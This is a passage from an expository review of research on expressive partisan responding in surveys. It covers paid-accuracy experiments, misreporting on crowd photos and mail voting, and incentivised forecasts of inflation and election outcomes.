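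One explanation is that small payments persuade most people who cheer to stop, and the rest of the gap consists of sincere disagreement and guesswork. Another is that the payment mainly signals that the researchers want accuracy, in which case its size matters little and a good appeal might replace it. The second explanation would undermine the estimate that cheering is worth less than 17 cents to many people, because that estimate assumes people weigh the prize against the value of cheering. None of these experiments offered enough money to rule out a minority who would keep cheering even if offered almost any ordinary sum to stop.

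### The results of 44 studies together

A reanalysis published in 2026 combined the raw data from 44 American studies, with 52 treatments meant to reduce expressive responding. It covers 242 questions, counting a question once for each study that included it. Treatment reduced the average partisan gap from about 19% of the scale to about 14%, a cut of one quarter. Paying for correct answers, as in 23 of the treatments, cut the gap by about a third. Weaker methods, such as appeals, made the average reduction smaller.

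A reduction of a third is much smaller than the 55% and 60% that Bullock and colleagues reported, but most of the difference disappears when the reductions are compared in absolute terms. Prior and colleagues' bias measure is not identical to the partisan gap, but the two usually gave similar results in the reanalysis.

| Payment for correct answers | Gap or bias without payment | Reduction | Share removed |
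|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | 0.115 | 0.054 | 47% |
| All 23 payment treatments | about 0.18 | about 0.06 | about a third |

In two of the three early results, payment removed about as much disagreement as it does on average. The early percentage reductions are high mainly because there was less disagreement to begin with. A reduction of 0.06 is half of a 0.12 gap but only a fifth of a 0.30 gap, which is roughly the size later researchers found on the most divisive topics.

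The choice of questions probably inflated the early percentages as well. Suppose two questions each have a true gap of 0.05 and payment has no effect. By chance, the unpaid group shows a gap of 0.10 on one question and none on the other. A researcher who drops the question without a gap will compare 0.10 with a paid gap of about 0.05 and conclude that payment halved the disagreement. The 2008 experiment was open to this error because the researchers used the unpaid group's answers both to select questions and as the baseline. They dropped only two of the ten questions, so the distortion may have been small. The 2012 experiment was less exposed because the researchers selected questions using answers that people gave before hearing about any payment.

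The pooled figure may still understate expressive responding, because some determined cheerleaders may give partisan answers despite the treatment, and those answers still count toward the remaining gap. Even on questions that researchers picked because they expected partisan bias, the parties largely agreed about which things were high and which were low. Across the 242 questions, the average Democratic and Republican answers had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

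Evidence of expressive responding is strongest for economic conditions, guns, immigration, minor news stories, voting methods and facts about presidents, such as their popularity. It is weakest for COVID-19, the social make-up of the parties and dating preferences. These differences may have little to do with the topics themselves, because 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic, and the evidence on voting methods and on dating each comes from a single article. A topic may seem to attract little expressive responding because the researchers who studied it used a weak method. The pooled data are therefore little help in predicting how much expressive responding a new topic, such as AI, will attract.

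## Telling deliberate misreporting from biased reasoning

Payment can shrink the partisan gap by discouraging misreporting or by making people think harder, as in the example of Ruth and the steel mill. A smaller gap therefore does not show which of the two happened.

For some purposes, such as measuring how far party loyalty filters what people take in, the cause doesn't matter, because misreporting and careless reasoning both make surveys exaggerate partisan differences. The cause does matter when a survey stands in for a judgment that people also make elsewhere, such as whether to believe a headline on their phone. Paying respondents removes an error from the data if it stops them misreporting, but if it makes them think harder about headlines, it hides the weakness researchers wanted to measure.

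### Two photographs

To detect misreporting directly, researchers need a question that hardly anyone could honestly get wrong. Such a question became available in January 2017, when the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. Half of them saw unlabeled photographs of the two crowds and answered "Which photo has more people?" Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photo of the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who had not voted.

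The nonvoters' error rate gives a rough estimate of how often people answer wrongly through carelessness. Subtracting it leaves about 12% of Trump voters whose wrong answers need another explanation. The other half of the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. This result is weaker evidence of deliberate misreporting, because someone who had never seen the photographs could honestly guess that the candidate he liked had drawn the bigger crowd.

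It is hard to say whether 12% is a lot. In Bullock and colleagues' model, people who are almost certain of the truth misreport only if they value cheering about as much as honesty, so only the keenest cheerleaders would misreport what the photographs show. More people might misreport when they are less sure of the answer. On the other hand, the survey took place during a public quarrel about these crowds, which gave people a stronger reason to cheer than most factual questions do.

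Trump voters are unlikely to have honestly seen the pictures differently, because Schaffner and Luks's participants had the photographs in front of them and the difference was plain. *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* explores how opposing partisans may perceive and remember the same footage of the Women's March differently. A more awkward possibility is that some Trump voters recognised the pictures, thought them misleading and sincerely answered about the real crowds instead of the photographs.

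Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, reports that their 1,018 participants answered in October 2019. Strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who leaned Republican. Participants who chose it were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. Some people may endorse outlandish claims to support their side, but the same link would appear if a few participants enjoyed giving absurd answers.

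### Voters who misstated how they had voted

Researchers can also catch false answers by checking them against official records. Florida's records show who voted by mail and who voted in person. In July 2020, while Trump was attacking mail voting as fraudulent, Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and their colleagues emailed a survey to registered voters in the state and received more than 11,000 responses. About 4,000 of these people had voted by mail in the general elections of both 2016 and 2018. Good Authority's *Do you usually vote by mail?* (2020) reports that roughly one in four Republicans in this group, and nearly one in three Republicans who supported Trump, said that they did not usually vote by mail, compared with 10% of Democrats and 15% of independents.

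Because the question asked how people "usually" vote, an honest answer could differ from the records. A man who voted at a polling station for thirty years and switched to voting by mail in 2016 might truthfully say that he usually votes in person. Smith, Shino and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking*, therefore looked separately at people who had voted by mail in all four statewide elections of 2016 and 2018, including the primaries. Trump supporters in this group were still more likely to deny that they usually voted by mail. Among people who had voted in person in both general elections, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to misstate how they usually voted.

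This comparison suggests that the errors were partisan, but not that they were deliberate. A Republican who voted in person could answer accurately without going against Trump's attacks on mail voting. One who voted by mail might have lied, or he might have thought first of the times he had voted in person and made an honest mistake. The researchers' interpretation changed. In the 2021 draft, they explained that they had intentionally written "misremember" rather than "misreport". They titled the version published in 2022 "Lying for Trump?", and Dolan (2024), in *Study reveals "lying for Trump" trend among mail-in voters in Florida*, quotes their conclusion that these voters "were lying for Trump".

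Trump supporters who followed political news closely misstated their voting habits about 12 percentage points more often than those who paid less attention. This could be deliberate, since they were the most likely to know which answer agreed with Trump, but they had also heard the most from him, which might have biased their memories. The better argument for deliberate misreporting is that few people would forget posting four ballots over two election years.

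Trump supporters who normally voted by mail were also more likely to say that they would vote in person that November and then vote by mail after all. This is weaker evidence, because three days after the survey closed, Trump announced that voting by mail was safe in Florida and encouraged people there to do it. Some of his supporters may have honestly planned to vote in person and then followed his advice.

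### Separating the thinking from the answer

The photographs and voting records show that some people probably misreport, but they don't show how much of the effect of payment comes from reducing misreporting. One way to find out is to delay telling people about the payment. In experiments published in 2018, participants had to work out which conclusion a set of figures from a social science study supported. Some learned only after reading the question that a correct answer would earn a small payment. By then they had presumably formed a view, biased or not, so the money should have affected mainly what they reported. It reduced the partisan slant in their answers, which suggests that some unpaid participants had understood unwelcome figures and misreported them. Participants also showed little partisan bias when they recalled the figures.

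*Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* uses "motivated learning" to mean absorbing welcome facts more readily than unwelcome ones, and "motivated responding" to mean giving a welcome answer despite having understood the evidence. Telling participants about payment only after they have seen the evidence is a good way to separate the two, but it works for only one question per person, because participants will expect to be paid for the next one. Even on that question, participants can rethink their answer once they learn about the payment.

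Peterson and Iyengar instead looked at which news articles people chose before they answered. Payment slightly narrowed the partisan divide in answers, but it didn't lead people to choose less partisan sources, as it might have if it made them reason more fairly. That makes misreporting a more likely explanation for the part of the divide that payment removed. Fairer reasoning remains possible, because someone can read the same article favoring their party more critically when money is at stake.

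Paid participants still preferred sources friendly to their own side, which helps explain why most of the divide remained when people were paid. Records of the same people's web browsing also showed partisan divides in information, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks. So the experiment provides evidence of misreporting in the answers that payment changed and of biased reasoning in the rest.

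### Methods that need no answer key

Paying respondents for correct answers doesn't work if they reject the official source used to check those answers. Someone who thinks officials covered up a crime, for example, will not accept an official report as proof of the correct answer. Several other methods avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to check the answers.

The simplest method is to ask people to be honest or accurate, as Prior and colleagues did, or to have them promise to be. Such a request can also make people think harder, so it doesn't separate deliberate misreporting from biased reasoning any better than payment does.

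Another method starts from the idea that people sometimes use one question to answer another. Suppose a restaurant has terrible food and excellent service. If the manager asks a customer only about the service, the customer may call it terrible because he wants to complain about the food. If the manager asks about the food first, the customer can complain about it and then rate the service fairly. Survey researchers call the question about the food an unasked question. They try to work out what partisans want to say, let them say it, and then ask the factual question. This should reduce misreporting without making anyone reason more carefully, so a smaller partisan gap would be evidence of misreporting in particular.

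Researchers have difficulty guessing what people want to say. For example, partisans tend to classify opinions they share as facts, but they do this less if they can first say whether they agree. In an exploratory analysis, asking whether they agreed with a statement worked better for opinions, and asking whether it was accurate worked better for facts. If people only needed to vent, the two questions should have worked about equally well. Adding a question can also change answers in unintended ways, by bringing new considerations to mind or clarifying what the factual question means.

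A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. A random half of the sample sees, say, three statements and reports only how many they believe. The other half sees the same three plus the one of interest. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.6, the researchers infer that 40% of people believe the extra statement. They can compare this figure with the share who say so when asked directly. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error on the 40% is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to detect a few points of cheerleading.

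The 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies gives average effects for each method:

| Method | Number of studies or treatments | Average change in the partisan gap | What it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 23 treatments | −0.06 | Misreporting and congenial inference |
| Honesty requests and pledges | 9 studies | −0.02 | Misreporting and congenial inference |
| Unasked questions | 12 studies | −0.02 | Mainly misreporting |
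| List experiments | Few | None detected | Misreporting aimed at an audience |

The studies don't support attributing 0.02 of the payment effect to misreporting and the rest to biased reasoning. They mostly covered different topics, and the effect of unasked questions varied a good deal. In the reanalysis, only one of the five articles that used unasked questions gave consistent evidence of expressive responding. A badly chosen unasked question won't reduce misreporting. Payment may have a larger effect partly because it encourages people to look up answers or say what they think researchers want to hear.

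The failure of list experiments is also weaker evidence against cheerleading than it looks. Anonymity removes the reason to misreport only for people who care what others think of their answers. Graham and Huber's experiment, described earlier, suggested that the satisfaction of answering is more internal, and a person can enjoy supporting her party even in a count that nobody can trace to her. Lists can still be useful for political subjects. In one study, conservatives endorsed progressive taxation more often in a list than when asked directly.

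### Rumours and a disputed election

These methods have detected the least expressive responding on the most alarming claims. Experiments published in 2018 tested whether Republicans really believed that Obama was a Muslim, and whether Democrats really believed that members of the federal government had known about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. None of the methods for discouraging expressive answers made a clear difference. The estimated amount of expressive responding was very small, though somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans.

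Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, examined false claims about the 2020 presidential election. Nearly 1,500 Republicans saw pairs of statements and chose the one more likely to be true. Overall, 57% chose the statement that Trump was the legitimate winner, and 53% chose the statement that voting machines had changed people's votes. By comparison, 9% chose the statement that the moon landing had been faked. Before seeing the pairs, one randomly assigned group had to promise to answer accurately. Another had the chance to say whether America would be better off if Trump were still president and whether pandemic restrictions had been worth the cost.

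The promise lowered the share choosing Trump as the legitimate winner by about 2 percentage points and the unasked questions raised it by about 3, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The unasked questions also raised by about 8 points the share agreeing that left-wing protesters had led the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, a change that is harder to attribute to chance. Perhaps asking about Trump reminded people of their loyalty to him, as naming President Bush may have done in Prior and colleagues' survey.

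Fahey concludes that people genuinely hold these beliefs. The experiment is evidence against the idea that most of the 57% were pretending, but it couldn't rule out a modest amount of pretence. The effect of the promise could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The average effect of honesty requests in other studies, about 2% of the scale, is well within that range.

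Graham and Yair (2023) used honesty requests, a list experiment and unasked questions to test whether people who said the election was stolen believed it, and found no expressive responding with any method. Those who were confident that the election had been stolen tended to give the same answer when asked again later, which had not been true of Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Stable answers make it unlikely that people were guessing on the spot, but they are weaker evidence against cheerleading, since a loyal supporter could give the same insincere answer every time.

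A different approach is to ask about stories researchers have made up. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet did this when they surveyed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an account from Nisbet's research centre at Northwestern University, describes how they invented pairs of plausible falsehoods, one critical of Democrats and one of Republicans. Nobody could have seen these stories before, so anyone who claimed to have seen one was misreporting or mistaken. Most participants neither claimed to have seen the falsehoods that suited their politics nor said they believed them.

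The invented stories are better at testing claims of having seen something than claims of believing it. A person who has never heard a story may sincerely believe it because it fits what he thinks of the other party. The responses became more partisan as Election Day approached, then soon returned to lower, more balanced levels. The researchers attribute the rise to the campaign temporarily strengthening motivated reasoning. But a campaign also gives people more reason to cheer, so the timing could also fit deliberate misreporting.

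The evidence on rumours therefore differs from the evidence on crowd sizes and voting methods. One possible reason is that a person looking at two photographs knows the truth, while a person asked about a secret plot has only a general opinion of the people accused. If he already has a low opinion of them, he can say "yes" without contradicting anything he knows.

### Who changes their answers

If expressive responding comes from party loyalty, strong partisans should do more of it, whether they misreport or reason in a biased way. Better educated people should do more of it too, because they are more likely to know which answer helps their party. They should also be more prone to congenial inference because explaining away unwelcome evidence takes some skill.

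The 2026 reanalysis had enough data to check both predictions, and neither held up. The treatments reduced the partisan gap as follows:

| Group | Gap without treatment | Reduction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.163 | 0.032 | About a fifth |
| Weak partisans | 0.155 | 0.041 | About a quarter |
| Strong partisans | 0.234 | 0.049 | About a fifth |

The reductions grow slightly with the strength of partisanship, but the difference between leaners and strong partisans could easily be chance, and it disappears when the reductions are expressed as a share of the original gaps. The reduction is slightly smaller among people with graduate degrees (about 0.044) than among those who had not gone beyond high school (about 0.058). This is the opposite of the expected direction, but it could also be chance.

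These results fit neither theory well, but they measure how much people changed their answers, not how much they had been cheering. In Bullock and colleagues' model, the keenest cheerleaders keep giving the party's answer even when paid not to. Misreporting could therefore be more common among strong partisans than among leaners, even if both groups respond about equally to a modest incentive. This would also fit Ross and Levy's finding that strong Republicans were more likely than leaners to choose the wrong photograph, because that test counts wrong answers directly and doesn't depend on anyone changing their answer.

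The result for education is harder to explain this way. Perhaps most people know that high unemployment is bad for the president's party, so education makes little difference to who can cheer. How closely people follow the news may predict cheering better. Attentive Trump supporters were more likely to misstate how they voted in Florida, and in the 2018 journal version of the photograph study, misreporting was more common among partisans more interested in politics.

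### Guesses and vague answers

Some of the partisan gap may arise without dishonesty or much bias. Suppose Ruth and Walt both know exactly how far unemployment fell under Reagan. Walt calls that "much better" and Ruth calls it "somewhat better". Their answers are a quarter of the scale apart, although neither has said anything false.

*A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) gives some support to the idea that the parties attach different meanings to such words, an idea Bartels had dismissed as a just-so story. Roush and Sood collected 187 factual questions from 47 American surveys conducted between 1986 and 2016, and compared the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered correctly. On average, the party that a fact favoured was only 6.5 percentage points more likely to know it. On 28% of the questions, that party was less likely to know it. Gaps were about 6.5 points larger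 when the possible answers were vague, such as "got better" or "probably happened", than when they were not.

The American National Election Study, the source of Bartels's evidence, often uses vague answer options, which may help explain why political scientists came to expect such large partisan gaps. But vagueness can't explain everything he found, since no reasonable meaning of "worse" fits the steep fall in inflation under Reagan. Partisan gaps also appeared in Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, where people answered on a numbered slider.

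Guessing is the other possible explanation for partisan gaps. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) asked people on Mechanical Turk about nine contested claims, such as whether Obama was born in the United States and what causes global warming. Some participants saw questions written in the style of commercial polls, which mentioned that some people believe the false answer and offered no "don't know" option. These participants were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party than when it didn't. Removing the remark about other people's beliefs made no clear difference. When the survey also offered "don't know" and told people that it was fine not to know, the gap fell to 21 points. In another analysis, counting an answer as knowledge only if the person was confident in it further reduced the gap by about half.

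Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap in commercial polls comes mainly from uninformed people guessing in their party's favour, and much less from informed people hiding what they know. Bullock and colleagues found something similar when they paid respondents for answering "don't know". In both studies, some of what looks like guessing may be weak but sincere disagreement. The result also doesn't show why uninformed people guess as they do, which may be cheerleading, congenial inference or an honest best estimate.

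## Paying for predictions whose answers nobody yet knows

People asked to predict next month's unemployment rate cannot already know the answer, however closely they follow the news. They have to judge from general impressions, such as how business is going and how far they trust the government. People asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe are in much the same position, so of the questions researchers have tested with payments, predictions are the most similar to questions about catastrophe.

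Betting on the future is a pay-for-correct design in which nobody knows the answers when people take the survey. The researchers pay for correct answers once the outcomes are known. Participants can't look up the answers, and they have no reason to guess what the researchers believe. Removing that reason to guess matters most for disputed claims, where people may reject the official source of the answer. For example, someone who thinks officials covered up fraud in the 2020 election can still bet on who will be president on a certain date.

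In Bullock and colleagues' model, paying for correct answers hardly affects people who are unsure which answer is right, and most people are less sure about the future than about the past. A partisan gap in predictions could therefore remain when respondents are paid, even if much of it came from cheerleading.

### Bets on Trump's return

After Trump lost the 2020 election, he and his allies predicted that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. By the following summer, rumours had spread that it would return him to office by the end of August. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) turned both predictions into bets.

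In late November 2020, researchers asked more than 900 Republicans on Mechanical Turk who would be president on 21 January, the day after the inauguration, and 26.6% said Trump. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president on that day and one that could win only if Joe Biden was. Only 20.9% took the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay in office apparently didn't think it was the more likely outcome. But some people may have reconsidered when asked a second time, and some Trump supporters may have taken the Biden ticket so that they might at least win money if Trump left office.

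The second study, in July 2021, avoided this problem by randomly dividing 4,885 people into two groups. One group said whether Trump would be president again by the end of August. The other answered the same question by choosing between tickets for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the unpaid group and 14.5% of the paid group predicted his return. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who made this prediction were sincere.

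The true figure could be a good deal lower. Chance could have hidden a real fall of about 3.5 points, nearly a quarter of 14.9%. The right ticket was also worth only about 10 cents on average, because nearly 5,000 people were competing for one prize. A Republican who predicted Trump's return despite thinking it very unlikely must have enjoyed cheering a lot, so 10 cents may not have been enough to change his answer.

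This test also counts careless respondents as sincere, because people who aren't reading the question won't change their answers for money. Without payment, 7.6% of Democrats predicted Trump's return, and with payment, 8.3% did. Some may have feared that it would happen, but many were probably answering carelessly, and some Republicans presumably were too.

A bet also tests only the prediction itself. In the same survey, 55% of the Republicans who were asked directly agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud. Most of them evidently didn't expect the alleged fraud to return Trump to office, so the bets can't show whether they sincerely believed the claim about the election.

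### Two surveys in the spring of 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Democrats and Republicans swapped places in how they rated the economy, by wider margins than after earlier elections. Researchers paid for economic predictions in two surveys that spring, and the two surveys led to nearly opposite conclusions.

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of more than 2,800 Americans that Matthew Graham, who had run the Trump bets with Omer Yair, conducted in April and May. Respondents predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that had not yet been published, and a randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct number. Without payment, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.)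 With payment, the gap was 0.38, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Graham concluded that the partisan gap was mostly genuine.

In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) conclude that most partisan disagreement about future inflation is "cheap talk", meaning answers that people don't believe and lose nothing by giving. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024, under Biden, and about 1,000 in late March 2025, under Trump. Roughly half of the second group had also been in the first. Participants forecast inflation over the next 12 months. All of them got $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. Some got a fixed $4 as their second payment, while others got up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came to the official figure.

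Supporters of each party expected higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Paying respondents for accuracy reduced the gap between the two groups' forecasts by 75% in the first survey and 66% in the second.

These percentages depend heavily on how Rholes and Wabitsch measured distance. In effect, they ranked each party's forecasts from lowest to highest, paired those of the same rank, and averaged the differences. Suppose three Democrats forecast 3%, 4% and 50%, and three Republicans forecast 2%, 2% and 3%. The differences are 1, 2 and 47 points, which average 16.7. If payment leads the third Democrat to say 5% instead of 50%, the average falls to 1.7, a reduction of 90%, even though the median forecasts are still 4% for Democrats and 2% for Republicans.

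Something like this seems to have happened in March 2025:

| Forecast of inflation | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Average Republican | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Gap between averages | 16.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Median Democrat | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Median Republican | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Gap between medians | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the parties' average inflation forecasts by 58%, but cut the gap between their medians by only 38%. A minority of Democrats gave very high forecasts when they weren't paid for accuracy, and payment eliminated most of those. Even with payment, the median Democrat expected twice as much inflation as the median Republican. In September 2024, the medians had been only one point apart without payment and almost equal with it.

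Carelessness alone can't explain the extreme forecasts, because they shifted from Republicans to Democrats when the presidency changed hands. Payment lowered the size of Democrats' forecasts by about 9 points in March 2025, roughly three times as much as in September, while its effect on Republicans went from large to negligible. But this doesn't show that people exaggerated deliberately. A Democrat alarmed by Trump's return might type 30% without considering what 30% inflation would be like, and the prospect of $10 might make her consider it. Rholes and Wabitsch count this as cheap talk, although it could equally be congenial inference.

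In Graham's survey, paid participants spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up, perhaps recent figures or professional forecasts. He also asked people to write down their thoughts before they answered, and payment made little difference to what they wrote. People apparently tried harder without reasoning more even-handedly, and the partisan gap stayed about the same.

### Why the two surveys disagree

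The political moment and the source of participants probably don't explain the conflict, because the surveys took place within weeks of each other and both recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. The year-long wait for payment probably doesn't explain it either. People usually value money less if they have to wait for it, so the wait should have weakened Rholes and Wabitsch's incentive.

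The choice of measure explains more. In a second analysis, Graham recorded only whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, and payment made no difference to the gap. That analysis would miss most of the change that Rholes and Wabitsch found, since someone who lowers her inflation forecast from 30% to 5% may still expect things to get worse. The two results are compatible if payment makes people's forecasts less extreme but rarely changes whether they expect the economy to improve or get worse.

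The payment rules also differed. Graham paid only for a correct number, so a wrong answer earned nothing, however close it was. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for closer forecasts, which gave people a reason to moderate their answers even if they had no hope of being exactly right. They also offered more money, though earlier experiments gave only weak evidence that larger payments have a larger effect. Neither survey randomly varied both the rule and the amount on the same questions, which would be necessary to separate their effects.

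Chance may also partly explain why Graham found that payment reduced the partisan gap by only 0.06 standard deviations. With 2,500 people divided evenly by party and payment, the margin of error on that reduction would be about 0.16. (His actual margin may be smaller, because he surveyed the same people more than once and could adjust for their earlier answers.) The true reduction could plausibly be as large as 0.22. In other studies, payment has reduced partisan gaps by about a third on average, which here would be 0.15. His result is therefore weak evidence that payment did less than usual.

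Even sincere forecasts may not be firmly held. After people gave their first forecast, Rholes and Wabitsch showed everyone the inflation projections of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and asked again. People typically moved about nine-tenths of the way to the Federal Reserve's figure. The second time, the researchers asked for the chances of various ranges of inflation rather than a single number, which may have limited some extreme answers. Even so, many people seem not to have been very attached to a number they had given minutes earlier.

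### The same payment, different predictions

Payment can affect one prediction and not another, even within a single survey. In early April 2020, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (*Polarization and public health*, 2020) asked 2,000 Americans to predict how many new COVID-19 cases the United States would confirm that month, and how many people would approve of Trump's response to the pandemic at the end of the month. The researchers told about half of them that ten people, picked at random, would receive $100 minus $1 for every percentage point their prediction was off.

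Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 new cases and strong Republicans about 172,000. Payment did not narrow this gap and may have widened it, but it did narrow the partisan gap in predictions of Trump's approval rating. The incentive was tiny in both cases, since an extra percentage point of error cost a participant about a cent on average, so its size can't explain why only one gap shrank. A more likely reason is that a question about the president's popularity gives partisans an obvious chance to cheer or boo. Prior and colleagues similarly found signs that naming President Bush made answers about the economy more partisan.

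In the week before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, asked 1,162 students and alumni of a public university to forecast inflation, unemployment and two exchange rates under each of the three main candidates. Everyone had a chance of winning one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could improve their chances by making accurate economic forecasts, and the other half by accurately forecasting unrelated things such as football results and temperatures.

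People expected a worse economy under the candidate they liked least than under their favourite. When they weren't paid for accurate predictions about the economy, their forecasts of the black-market price of a US dollar differed by an average of 471 pesos between the two candidates. Payment reduced that difference by 110 pesos, or just under a quarter. The reductions for inflation and unemployment were less than a tenth and could have been due to chance.

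Marino Fages describes the exchange rate as probably the easiest sign of the economy's health for Argentines to follow. If so, the result fits Bullock and colleagues' model, which predicts that payment works best on people who have some idea of the truth. But the result also makes it harder to say which topics attract cheering. Payment greatly changed inflation forecasts in the United States but hardly changed them in Argentina, where prices were rising by about 12% a month and few people could ignore the increases.

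### Gloom about the other side

Partisans can be too hopeful about their own side, too gloomy about the other, or both. Marino Fages could measure the two separately because participants made a forecast for each possible winner. Payment mainly made participants less gloomy about what would happen if an opponent won. It did little to lower their hopes for their own candidate, and it slightly raised their hopes about unemployment under that candidate.

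The American inflation forecasts changed in a similar way. Payment most affected people whose party was out of power, who were also the ones predicting high inflation. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments with news headlines, payment similarly made people more willing to accept true news that was unwelcome to their side, but it did not make them less willing to accept false news that favored their side.

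The bets of November 2020 are an exception. Most Republicans hoped Trump would stay in office, but about a fifth of those who predicted it dropped that prediction when they chose a ticket. Perhaps people give up a hope more easily when the alternative is a definite event that most news reports already treat as settled. Predictions about the economy under one's favourite candidate leave more room for optimism.

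### Waiting for the answer

These studies differ in what they asked, how they paid and how long participants had to wait:

| Study | Prediction | Reward for accuracy | Wait for the answer | Partisan gap, unpaid and paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | New COVID-19 cases in April 2020 | Up to $100 for ten people | Less than a month | Not narrower when paid |
| Graham and Yair, second study | Trump's return by the end of August 2021 | Ticket for a $500 draw | One to two months | 7.3 and 6.2 points |
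| Graham's 2025 survey, reported by Dolan | Growth, unemployment and inflation | $2 for a correct number | Until the official release | 0.44 and 0.38 standard deviations |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, March 2025 | Inflation over the next year | Up to $10 | A year | 3.2 and 2.0 points (medians) |
| Marino Fages | Black-market dollar after the election | Better odds of a $100 prize | Months | 471 and 361 pesos |

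The gaps in the last column can't be ranked because they are in different units and the Argentine gap compares forecasts for two candidates rather than the answers of two parties.

In every study, participants could expect to learn the answer within about a year and to be there to collect the money. Even so, researchers have to offer the bets while the answer is still unknown. Graham and Yair point out that nobody used bets to test the rumour that Obama was born abroad, although, until he released his birth certificate, people could have bet on whether he would.

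The Argentine experiment came closest to asking people for forecasts they might never be paid for. It asked about the economy under each of three candidates, only one of whom could win, so the forecasts about the other two could never be checked. Someone certain that a candidate would lose had almost no financial reason to think carefully about the economy under that candidate. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody who predicted it correctly could collect the payment.

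## Whether people act on what they say

When researchers cannot pay survey respondents for accurate answers, they can check whether respondents act on what they say. Someone who expects 30% inflation has a reason to buy a car now, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to pay into a pension. If people give something up to act on their answers, it is harder to dismiss those answers as cheerleading. However, political scientists disagree about what it would prove if people's behavior matched their answers.

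### Answers that predict votes

In the 2008 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, the link between people's factual answers and their voting plans was about 40% weaker when people could win a prize for correct answers. Bullock and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveys exaggerate the link between factual beliefs and votes, because partisan cheerleading distorts the answers.

As an extreme case, imagine an electorate in which everyone knows that unemployment fell and everyone votes for their own party. When respondents aren't paid for correct answers, every Democrat says unemployment got "worse" and every Republican says "better", so the answers predict every vote. If they are paid, they all say "better" and the answers no longer predict votes. A researcher who saw only the unpaid answers might think that beliefs about unemployment decided the election, when they played no part in it.

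Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, interpret the same result differently. If unpaid answers predict votes better than paid ones, they may be the better guide to what people will do, and paying respondents may remove something worth measuring.

Malka and Adelman argue that the loyalty behind a survey answer can also lead people to act. Ruth says "worse" because she dislikes Reagan, and the same dislike makes it satisfying to vote against his party and put a sign on her lawn. They add that the people most inclined to cheer seem to be the most engaged in politics, and so the most likely to act on their loyalties. In the photograph experiment, Trump voters chose the wrong picture more often than Clinton voters did, by 9 percentage points among people without a college education and by 25 points among people with one. The 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies gives their claim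 less support, since it found no sign that treatments change educated people's answers more than other people's.

Malka and Adelman also argue that disloyalty to one's party has worse consequences outside a survey. If Ruth praises Reagan's economy at a union meeting, she may lose friends. Praising it in private, to a researcher who offers her a dollar, is much easier. Malka and Adelman think the phrase "cheap talk", which people sometimes use to dismiss party-friendly survey answers, better describes what partisans concede for money.

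Even if Ruth sincerely admits that unemployment fell, her vote need not change. She can decide that the Democratic majority in the House of Representatives deserves the credit. Malka and Adelman cite an experiment by Martin Bisgaard in which partisans often accepted unwelcome economic news, then changed their minds about whether the president was responsible for it. In other research, people accepted that their preferred candidate had made false statements but still supported him.

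Malka and Adelman conclude that people who give a false answer that favors their party very probably either believe it or will act as if they do. They therefore see advantages in naming the president in factual questions, which Prior and colleagues advise against. Reminding Ruth of the parties may make her answer a worse measure of what she has noticed about unemployment but a better measure of the loyalties that guide her.

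The 2008 result cannot settle this dispute, partly because it compares one survey answer with another. Participants said how they planned to vote, but nobody checked whether they voted that way. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* points out that a survey's design can also strengthen or weaken the apparent link between economic evaluations and votes.

### Elections charge nothing for mistakes

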